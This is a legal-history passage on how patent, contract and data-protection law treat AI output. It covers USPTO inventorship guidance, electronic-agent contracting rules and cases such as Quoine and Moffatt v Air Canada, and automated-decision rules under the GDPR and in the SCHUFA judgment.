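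### The withdrawal of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review Biden's AI policies and revise them to promote American leadership. On 28 November the new director of the Patent Office, John Squires, withdrew Vidal's guidance in full, a little over 21 months after she issued it.

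The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) is about two pages long and gives only legal reasons. Squires argued that the Pannu factors decide which of several people are joint inventors. Since an AI system is not a person, someone who works alone with one raises no question of joint inventorship. The only question is whether she conceived the invention, by the same standard as for any other invention. When several people work with AI, the Pannu factors still apply among them. The USPTO made the connection with Trump's order in an alert about the change.

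Squires also wrote that AI systems are "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. In his view, they may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention.

The legal argument for rescinding the 2024 guidance is sound, but limited. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* defends it on the ground that the Pannu factors presuppose at least one other human contributor. The 2024 test was also flawed, because a person working alone could qualify as an inventor by contributing significantly to an invention that no human had conceived as a whole. But the argument should make patents harder to get. If the machine's share doesn't count, its user must have conceived the whole invention, whereas in 2024 a significant part was enough.

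### A cancer drug under both guidances

The Patent Office published worked examples with the 2024 guidance. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) describes the simpler one, in which Ruth and Morgan own a business that makes remote-control cars. They ask a free AI system for an original design for a transaxle, the unit that combines a car's gearbox and axle. They are not inventors of the AI's design, even if Morgan builds it exactly as shown. But if the design does not work and they find the necessary changes by experiment, they are inventors of the improved version.

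In a harder USPTO example, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, an AI system generates a molecule. Marisa, a professor, wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated protein. Raghu, her university's AI expert, runs about 20,000 known compounds through an existing program that predicts how strongly each will bind, and they keep the best six. Such compounds tend to fail later, for example because the body absorbs them badly or they are toxic.

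Raghu therefore builds a second system, Molecule Optimizer. Marisa chooses five properties that a successful drug should have, sets the best range for each, and combines them into a single score. Raghu trains a neural network to predict the score of any molecule. The new system turns a compound into a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers to raise the predicted score, and turns the result back into a chemical structure. Marisa makes and tests some of its early suggestions, and Raghu adjusts the system based on the results. They then feed in the six compounds and get six altered ones. Marisa makes and tests the altered compounds and finds that MID_1 is the best candidate. The university applies for a patent on it.

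In 2024, Marisa and Raghu counted as joint inventors. They had built Molecule Optimizer for this specific problem, which made it an "essential building block" of MID_1, so they had contributed significantly to its conception. Their contribution was not insignificant in quality because MID_1 could not have existed without it, and they had done more than explain known science. Marisa had also completed the conception by recognising that MID_1 could treat the cancer.

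Lauren, the data scientist who trained the first program, was not an inventor. MID_1 might not have existed without her, since her program picked the six compounds, but she had trained it for general use, without Marisa's problem in mind. Under this reasoning, people who design a system for a particular purpose can claim what it finds, while the makers of a general-purpose model usually cannot.

Under the 2025 guidance, someone must have had MID_1 in mind. Neither Marisa nor Raghu did before Molecule Optimizer ran. They had a research plan, with a target, five ranges and a way of scoring candidates, but no molecule. After the run, both could read the structure on a screen, and Marisa could make it. Squires did not settle whether reading a machine-produced structure counts as forming the idea of it.

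*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) discusses two older decisions that reached opposite results. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the researcher whose tests first confirmed a compound's activity was not its inventor, because somebody else had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had previously conceived the active compound, so the researcher who identified it among several candidates was the inventor. If Molecule Optimizer conceived MID_1, then Marisa, like MacMillan, only confirmed that it worked. If Molecule Optimizer is laboratory equipment, nobody conceived MID_1 before her, and she can argue that picking it out was the conception.

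Classing AI as a tool could therefore determine who counts as the inventor. It would help Marisa, but it would also help Ruth and Morgan, whom the Patent Office had turned away in 2024, because they too could read the AI's finished design and recognise that it should work. To exclude them, an examiner would have to hold that reading a finished design is not conception, and that could exclude Marisa as well.

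The test also depends on how many people worked on the invention. Because both Marisa and Raghu worked on MID_1, the Pannu factors still apply to them in 2025, and an examiner who repeated the 2024 analysis would reach the same result. If Marisa had also been a programmer and had done everything herself, the factors would not apply and she would need to show that she had conceived the complete invention. It would be odd if she could improve her position by hiring Raghu, so a court would probably require joint inventors to have conceived the whole invention between them.

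An examiner would probably never take the analysis this far, because she would see two names on a form, each with a signed declaration, and under either guidance would presume both were correct. A company that wanted to sell a cheaper copy of the drug would have much more reason to investigate how Marisa and Raghu found MID_1. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent specialists, therefore advise applicants to record their own idea of an invention before they use AI, and to keep their prompts and the responses.

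### Did the Patent Office go back to calling AI a tool?

Squires's guidance looks like a return to the tool framing at a time when AI was doing more of the inventing. The patent lawyers Goldstein and Holman call the comparison with laboratory equipment a legal fiction and offer four cases against it. An AI system ranked adalimumab first among existing drugs for treating a rare immune disease, and a patient went into long-term remission on it after other treatments had failed. Researchers used generative models to produce nearly 30 million possible antibiotics, made 22 of them, and found one, DN1, that was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a new target for treating lung scarring and rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that target. An AI system from the Chinese technology company Tencent generated, tested and repeatedly improved an enzyme until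 it stayed active at about 85 degrees Celsius.

The researchers had already identified the signalling pathway that adalimumab blocks, so the AI system chose among known drugs, whereas nobody knew DN1's structure until a model generated it. Goldstein and Holman say that they lack the evidence to decide who invented any of these things. But they need only show that the systems do work that a person could get credit for, and the Patent Office had accepted in 2024 that AI systems could do such work.

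The 2025 guidance's comparison of AI with equipment is hard to sustain, because the guidance also says that AI may "generate ideas", which a microscope doesn't do. To support the passage, Squires quoted judgments saying that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others", but those others were people, such as the scientists whom Samuel Morse consulted about his telegraph. Judges in such cases examined the helpers' contributions and found them insufficient to make the helpers inventors, whereas Squires ruled out that inquiry for AI.

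Rich and Borella see less of a change. Both guidances presume that the named inventors are the real ones, exclude AI as an inventor, apply the Pannu factors when several people are involved, and cover designs and plants as well as ordinary inventions. Since the case law had not changed, Rich and Borella attribute the difference to the new administration, and compare it to telling referees which rules to emphasise. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. That description fits people who work alone with AI, for whom the test did change, but Rich and Borella's view is more accurate for teams.

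The Patent Office moved back towards describing AI as a tool, but it held throughout that only a human being can be an inventor. AI's growing capability does not seem to have influenced the move in either direction. Squires excluded AI as an inventor "regardless of" its sophistication, because it is not a person, and did not argue that it contributes less than Vidal had thought. New technology is therefore less likely to undermine his position than the 1978 view of computers as inert instruments, which a better computer could disprove. His comparison of AI with laboratory equipment is more vulnerable to new technology, but the ban on AI inventors does not depend on it.

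In 2025 the Copyright Office was separating the human and machine contributions to pictures, while the Patent Office stopped considering the machine's contribution at all. The difference is partly justified, because a copyright examiner can register the words of a comic book without the pictures, but a patent cannot cover only the human contribution to a molecule.

### Critics and the missing inventor

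Patently-O's *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy* (2025) argues that the new guidance effectively presumes human inventorship whenever any person is willing to sign the oath. It acknowledges conceptual problems in Vidal's approach but says that approach at least gave officials a standard to apply. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor whom ETCentric quotes, suspects that applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions, that the Patent Office will let them, and that the patents will be in trouble when their owners try to enforce them.

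The presumption predates Squires, and examiners under Vidal rarely had the means to test it. But she had given them a reason to reject a claim if evidence emerged that a machine had done the inventing, and had reminded applicants of their duty to disclose such evidence. Applicants who now believe that AI is only equipment may see nothing to disclose. They are not lying if they sign the oath with that belief, so Lemley's prediction may be too harsh on many of them, even if he is right about their patents.

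Goldstein and Holman think the resulting patents could be impossible to correct. American law lets a patent owner correct an honest mistake about inventorship, but a patent can be invalid if the mistake cannot be corrected. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because the owner could not find a missing co-inventor and so could not add him. An owner could not add an AI system as an inventor either.

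The comparison with *Fortress Iron* is limited because the man left off that patent was an inventor under the statute, and an AI system cannot be one. The Patent Office argued in 2024 that, for this reason, a patent that omits an AI system does not omit anyone the law requires it to name. A challenger would have a stronger argument that the people named on the patent never had the complete idea. That argument does not require AI to be an inventor, and the 2025 guidance supports it by requiring full conception. The guidance gives the patent owner little protection in court because it lacks the force of law.

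In July 2024 the IPKat blog defended the 2024 approach and suggested that the problem would seldom matter. It expected people to have contributed significantly to any valuable AI-assisted invention, because the most capable systems were built for specific problems and needed creative prompting. It added that once machines routinely invent in a field, patent offices will find their products too obvious to patent. The second argument is still persuasive, but the first has become weaker. By June 2026 PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) described AI agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design and materials research. An agent that plans its own experiments leaves less for its user to conceive, and general-purpose systems now do work that once needed specialised ones.

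Doubt about who made an AI-assisted invention can lower its value even before a judge rules. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers and investors should treat this doubt as a separate risk and include it in the valuation. Goldstein and Holman expect companies to keep more discoveries secret instead of patenting them, though they concede that drug regulators' disclosure rules limit this in medicine.

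They propose that Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, abolish the inventor's oath, and let an invention's owner apply without naming any inventor. Like Britain's section 9(3) on computer-generated works, this would assign the result to somebody without requiring a human creator. It would avoid the British contradiction over originality, because patent law compares an invention with what was already known and does not require a personal touch. But Congress would have to decide who owns an invention that nobody conceived, because the proposed words "legal or equitable owner" do not specify whether that is the AI system's developer, its user, the user's employer, or someone else.

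Without such a law, the courts will decide what conception requires, and they may take years. Rivals usually challenge a drug patent only when the drug is worth copying. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval.

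## Contract law and programs that make agreements, 1996 to 2026

Copyright and patent offices ask whether a person did enough to own what a machine produced, but in contract disputes the person behind the machine often wants to avoid responsibility for what it did. Lawyers traditionally describe a contract as a match between two expressions of will, an offer and an acceptance. Suppose a carmaker's computer orders brake pads whenever stock falls below a set level, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges delivery. Nobody at either company intended that particular purchase or knows about it, so either company could later say that it never agreed.

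English judges faced a simpler version of this problem in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), which involved a ticket machine at a car park. Lord Denning held that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. The owner has already fixed the price and terms, so he need not know that the driver exists. This reasoning suits a machine that offers everyone the same bargain, but it is harder to apply when a program works out the price or when each side uses a program. *Spirits in the Material World*, an early article on software agents in commerce, begins its list of doctrinal difficulties with requirements that only legal persons can meet.

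### The rules of 1996 and 1999

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws, which bind nobody until a legislature enacts them. Its Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) dealt largely with companies whose computers exchanged orders in a standard format. Article 13 treats a message as the sender's own if it came from a system that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, programmed to operate automatically. This avoids the puzzle about will, because nobody has to have intended the particular message. The receiver may generally assume the message is what the sender meant, unless the receiver knew or should have known of an error in transmission.

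In the United States, contract law is mainly state law, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers, drafts uniform statutes for the states to adopt. Gabriel (2000), a member of its drafting committee on electronic transactions, dates the committee to 1997 in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. The committee produced the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), whose drafters listed UNCITRAL's model law among their sources. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the act, and a federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, has a similar rule that also covers New York.

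The 1999 Act introduced the "electronic agent", a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages independently, without an individual's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. In their official comment on this section, the drafters wrote that a lack of human intention at the moment of contracting doesn't matter because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

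The program's action itself creates the contract, which looks like the decision-maker framing, but the drafters insisted that the program was a tool. The two framings are compatible in contract law because a court needs only an act and a person bound by it.

### A tool that might become autonomous

In their 1999 comment on the definition, the drafters wrote that an electronic agent is a tool of the person who employs it. That person is generally responsible for the results "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". CONTU, the American copyright commission, had taken much the same view of computers in 1978. The drafters had assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they thought it conceivable that, "within the useful life of this Act", someone would create electronic agents with "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted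 a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on computers that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. If such agents were created, the drafters wrote, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

CONTU had asked Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching the technology, but both could put off responding. The 1999 drafters chose a better mechanism by leaving the response to courts, which have to decide a case once somebody brings it. They were also right about the technology, because 27 years later the Act is still in force and AI agents choose steps that nobody specified.

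It is less clear how the drafters expected courts to read the definition "accordingly". If they meant that a learning program should still count as an electronic agent, judges hardly need to be told, because the definition does not mention preset instructions and an AI agent fits the words "used independently" better than a bookshop's website does. Judges could instead exclude autonomous programs from the definition, but contracts made by those programs would then lose the protection of section 14 and the certainty the Act was meant to provide.

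The most far-reaching reading starts from the drafters' reason for holding users responsible, which is that tools have no volition. A program with something like volition might then call for the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A person who sends an assistant to buy something is generally bound only by purchases that the assistant had authority to make or that the seller reasonably believed were authorized.

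The text gives this reading little support. The invitation concerns the definition of an electronic agent, whereas section 9 determines whose act a message is. There the drafters again called the electronic agent "the tool" and explained that they wanted to prevent anyone from ascribing a message to a machine. They invited courts to update the description of the program, but did not clearly invite them to change the attribution rule. The official comments are not binding, though judges often rely on them.

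### From the programmer to the user

UNCITRAL returned to contracts made by programs in a 2005 treaty, the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. Under Article 12, a contract between a program and a person, or between two programs, is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. The convention uses the neutral term "automated message system" instead of "electronic agent". It also lets a person who makes a typing error while dealing with such a system withdraw the mistaken input in some circumstances. It has no comparable rule for errors by the system itself, although the idea came up during drafting that a party should not bear the risk of messages its system generated in a way it could not reasonably have anticipated.

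That idea became an article 19 years later, in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted on 11 July 2024. In 2018 the Czech government had asked UNCITRAL's staff to monitor the legal side of AI and of "smart contracts", programs that can carry out agreements automatically. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the older texts assumed systems that one or both parties had programmed or operated. Companies now often use systems that somebody else designed, trained and runs. Article 7 therefore attributes a system's action as the parties have agreed or, if they have not agreed, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

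Courts are to identify the user from all the circumstances, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not know about the individual action, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. Attribution does not settle liability, which other law governs.

Article 8 addresses unexpected actions, such as a purchasing system that orders a thousand times the usual quantity. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

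1. the party whose system it was could not reasonably have expected the action; and
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The article is optional. Some delegates considered it unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law, while others thought it might help some countries. Parties can also agree to exclude it.

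For the first time, UNCITRAL stated expressly that its rules cover "non-deterministic" systems, which may give different outputs for the same input. It avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that a system has a will of its own. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". UNCITRAL thus revised its attribution rule 28 years after the first model law, but changed its description of the systems only slightly. The choice of words matters less than it seems, because the guide's list of actions that the law covers includes the rejection of an insurance claim, which a customer could reasonably call a decision.

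UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to determine what a party intended or knew when its system acted, but left the question to judges. Judges in Singapore had already disagreed about it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose from an error on a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine ran the exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software normally set its prices from other orders on the exchange, but Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

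On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the supply of orders dried up. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

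Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But B2C2's software had no knowledge in the ordinary sense, and everyone at B2C2 learned of the trades only afterwards.

Four of the five judges considered the programmer's state of mind, because both sides' software was deterministic and did only what it had been programmed to do. Boonen's reasons for choosing 10 bitcoin explained the price. The judges asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept that price, and had meant to profit from this. They also considered anything that he or someone running the software learned before the trades. They accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to protect his system and had not foreseen the chain of failures. They also held that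 the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test left out the most important evidence, the state of the market when the trades took place. Boonen had written to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He thought the answer was obvious and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

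The majority's concern for certainty has some merit. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would harm an innocent buyer, but traders would then not know whether their trades would stand until a judge ruled.

Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents, however, because a court can use the standard of a reasonable trader whatever kind of program made the trade. The majority's approach depends on a programmer whose intentions explain the price, and the developer of a language model has no view on what a particular user's agent should pay for ether. The majority's test would still cover someone who discovers that an agent is exploiting other people's errors and leaves it running, but in most cases there would be nobody whose knowledge the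 court could examine. The trial judge had limited his reasoning to deterministic programs, and expected the law to develop for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

Article 8 of the 2024 model law is closer to Mance's approach, since it depends on what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. It might still not have helped Quoine. UNCITRAL's guide does not fix the moment at which a court should test the other party's knowledge. B2C2's staff knew nothing in the middle of the night, but by morning, when the firm wanted to keep the bitcoin, Boonen had written his email. Quoine's terms also made completed orders irreversible, so B2C2 could have argued that traders on the exchange had agreed to exclude the article.

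### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

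Air Canada argued, according to the law firm Lerners, that it was not liable for information from any agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. This argument would also have covered its human staff. The tribunal wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". People often cite the tribunal's description as the airline's own claim. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law similarly prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system, and some legislatures have since barred defendants from blaming an "autonomous" AI.

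The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not a contract for a cheaper fare made by the chatbot. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt relied on the chatbot's inaccurate information. Attributing the chatbot's words to Air Canada would therefore not have been enough to make the airline liable. Moffatt might have lost if the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still invented a refund policy.

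Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot could have been a list of scripted answers. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. That is fair, but the tribunal didn't need a deeper analysis to reject an argument that would have freed the airline from responsibility for almost everything its representatives told customers.

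### The wrong car seat

Suppose Dana, who lives in Maine, tells a shopping agent to buy a car seat for her four-year-old for no more than $200. The agent compares dozens of shops and spends $180 on a clearance infant seat that is too small and can't be returned. The shop's website processes the order without any employee seeing it.

Dana might argue that there was no contract because she never agreed to buy an infant seat. But the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* enacts the uniform Act's rule almost unchanged, so two electronic agents can form a contract that neither party has seen. She could also argue that the purchase was not her act because she didn't write the program. In 1999 the drafters referred to the person "operating or programing the machine" as if the operator and the programmer were usually the same person. But the company that built the agent did not want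 the seat, and the order carried Dana's name and card, so a court would very probably treat the order as hers.

The Act does help people who make mistakes when dealing with machines, but only if they make the mistake themselves. If Dana had tapped the wrong seat on a website that gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she could have cancelled by notifying the shop promptly and returning the seat unused. The drafters wanted this rule to encourage sellers to add confirmation screens. But Dana's program made the error, and the Act leaves errors by electronic agents to the ordinary law of mistake. A confirmation screen would not have protected her either, because the agent would have clicked "confirm".

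Under ordinary contract law, American courts may release a mistaken buyer if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The shop received a normal order for one infant seat, so Dana probably has to keep it. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law would give the same result, because she used the agent to buy the seat and, even if she could not reasonably have expected its choice, the shop had no reason to know that.

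If the agent had ordered 400 seats for delivery to her flat, Dana would have a good case under either set of rules, because any shopkeeper would have suspected an error. Agency law would probably give similar results. If she had sent her nephew with her card and he had come back with one infant seat, the shop could reasonably have believed he had authority to choose it, but not to buy 400. So even the boldest reading of the 1999 comment would change little for an ordinary wrong purchase.

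The case is harder if the agent orders a single infant seat and writes "for a four-year-old" in the delivery notes. The note reveals the mistake, and under the 1999 Act it counts as received even if no individual knows of it. That does not mean the shop knows of the mistake. A judge who followed the majority in *Quoine* would ask what the website's programmer had in mind, and Dana would lose. Mance would ask what a reasonable shopkeeper who had read the note would have thought, and Dana would have a strong claim. The majority's answer will become harder to defend as shops install AI systems that can read such notes and act on them.

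Dana might instead claim against the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL deliberately left that relationship to other law, so the result would depend on the company's terms and consumer protection law. If she lived in the European Union, she could usually return the seat anyway, because consumers there have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases.

### Applying the old texts to AI agents

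Lawyers who have examined purchases by AI agents mostly start from existing legal texts. Proskauer's analysis of hypothetical agents with significant autonomy describes the legal basis for electronic transactions as "well-established", though the agents are new. Much of that basis also exists outside the United States. The UN Information Service (2024) reports that more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce. These laws settle whether programs can make contracts, but give much less guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent chooses badly.

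The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts proposals for European law, has been working on that question. In 2025 it adopted principles and model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft dated 28 May 2026, builds on those rules and on UNCITRAL's 2024 model law. The Institute had not yet approved the draft. Like the 2026 government guidance on AI agents, it would not bind courts, though companies could write its terms into their contracts.

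Model terms suit the 2024 law because it lets parties agree in advance how to attribute actions and who bears the risk of unexpected ones. Two companies whose systems trade every day can negotiate such an agreement once and rely on it for years. But Dana had never dealt with the car-seat shop, and the only terms between them are the ones her agent accepted.

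## Automated decisions about people in European and Australian law, 1978 to 2026

Dana chose to let a program shop for her, but people who apply for a loan, a job or a state benefit usually have no say in whether a program handles the application. A wrong result can also harm them much more than a mistake over a car seat. Legislators in Europe and Australia accepted decades ago that a computer could in effect decide such cases. European law restricts automated decisions and gives people rights against them, while Australian law permits them in large parts of government through a deeming rule, which treats the computer's decision as an official's.

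### France's rule of 1978

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. After the outcry the government appointed a commission on computing and civil liberties, and parliament adopted an act on the subject on 21 December 1977. The act created a data protection authority, CNIL, whose first report, *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980), dates the act to 6 January 1978. That was six months before CONTU told the American Congress that a computer was an inert instrument.

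Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court judging someone's behaviour may not base its decision on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private companies may use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

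The legislators limited what a human decision could rest on and did not describe the computer as deciding anything. The rule for courts is fairly easy to apply, because a profile either formed part of the basis for a judgment or did not. The rule for everyone else depends on the word "sole". An official who reads a profile, thinks for a moment and agrees with it can claim his own opinion as a second basis.

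### From the 1995 directive to Article 22

When the European Commission revised its proposed data protection directive in 1992, it explained why the directive needed a similar rule. Software was becoming more sophisticated and its results looked objective and beyond dispute, so the Commission feared that human decision-makers would give them too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. This concern was at least as much about the decision-makers as about the machines, and better machines would not remove it, since people defer more readily to a program that is usually right.

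In the Commission's examples, an employer could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerized psychological test. A cash machine could refuse a customer who had reached her credit limit, because the refusal did not involve an assessment of her personality. A lender could approve loans on an automatic score alone, but if the score was bad, the lender had to protect the applicant, for example by having a person study the case before giving a final answer. The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused because a job-seeker is in no position to bargain with an employer.

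The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* became law in October 1995. Its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states implemented this right differently. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 let people object in writing but did not generally prohibit automated decisions, whereas Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic had stricter rules, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*.

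The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, replaced these national versions with one text. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The legislators thus accepted the consent exception that the Commission had rejected in 1992, although job-seekers had no more bargaining power than before. People who consent or enter a contract have the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

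Article 22 is worded as a "right not to be subject to a decision", which leaves it unclear whether the person must assert the right. In *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), the European Banking Federation argued against reading it as a full prohibition, pointing out that human decisions are often biased and that automated ones could be fairer. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The difference matters because most people who are refused a loan do not know how the lender reached its decision.

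#### What a human check has to do

In their guidelines, the authorities ruled out token human involvement, since a company could otherwise avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click "confirm" on every result. The person who checks a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the program's results and has no real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. This follows from the Commission's reasoning in 1992, when it feared that officials would always defer to the machine.

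The test is sensible but hard to apply from outside. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office reviews 200 automated refusals a day and overturns none of them in a year. He has about two minutes for each, which suggests he is approving them without thinking. But a clerk who checked every file carefully would also overturn very few if the program were accurate. An investigator would need to know what information the clerk saw, whether he could ask for more, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the program. A claimant who receives a letter with the clerk's name on it can find out almost none of this.

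### A credit score as the decision

The case that tested Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman known in the court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate one, the agency assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has.

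OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which treated the score as a tool that lenders used. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

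The Court answered on 7 December 2023 that it could be. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), takes the article's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and includes "measures" that affect people. The judges concluded that the concept was broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
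2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judges' strongest argument was that OQ could otherwise be left with no way to get an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and she could not demand an explanation from it. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition,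 which people need not invoke individually.

The Court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is covered, but it is unclear whether one that refuses six in ten of them is. The second condition also excludes few scores under this approach, because computers calculate practically all of them. Whether an agency breaks the law then depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not fully know. This is a fair objection, though an agency that sells scores to banks has a good idea of what banks do with them.

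The judgment did not establish that SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. German law allowed scoring under certain conditions, and the Wiesbaden court had to determine whether that law was sufficient authorisation. The court had serious doubts, partly because the German rule regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

Judges had now changed the official description of a machine's output from information that somebody uses to a decision in its own right. They also extended responsibility to the company that produced the output, while the bank remained responsible. This revision came 28 years after the directive and did not result from any great advance in credit scoring. The technique in OQ's case was a kind of statistics that the Commission already had in mind in 1992.

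### Britain and the Commission loosen the rule

Britain kept a version of the GDPR, including Article 22, as national law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the authorities' test into the statute. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test easier or harder to meet without a new act.

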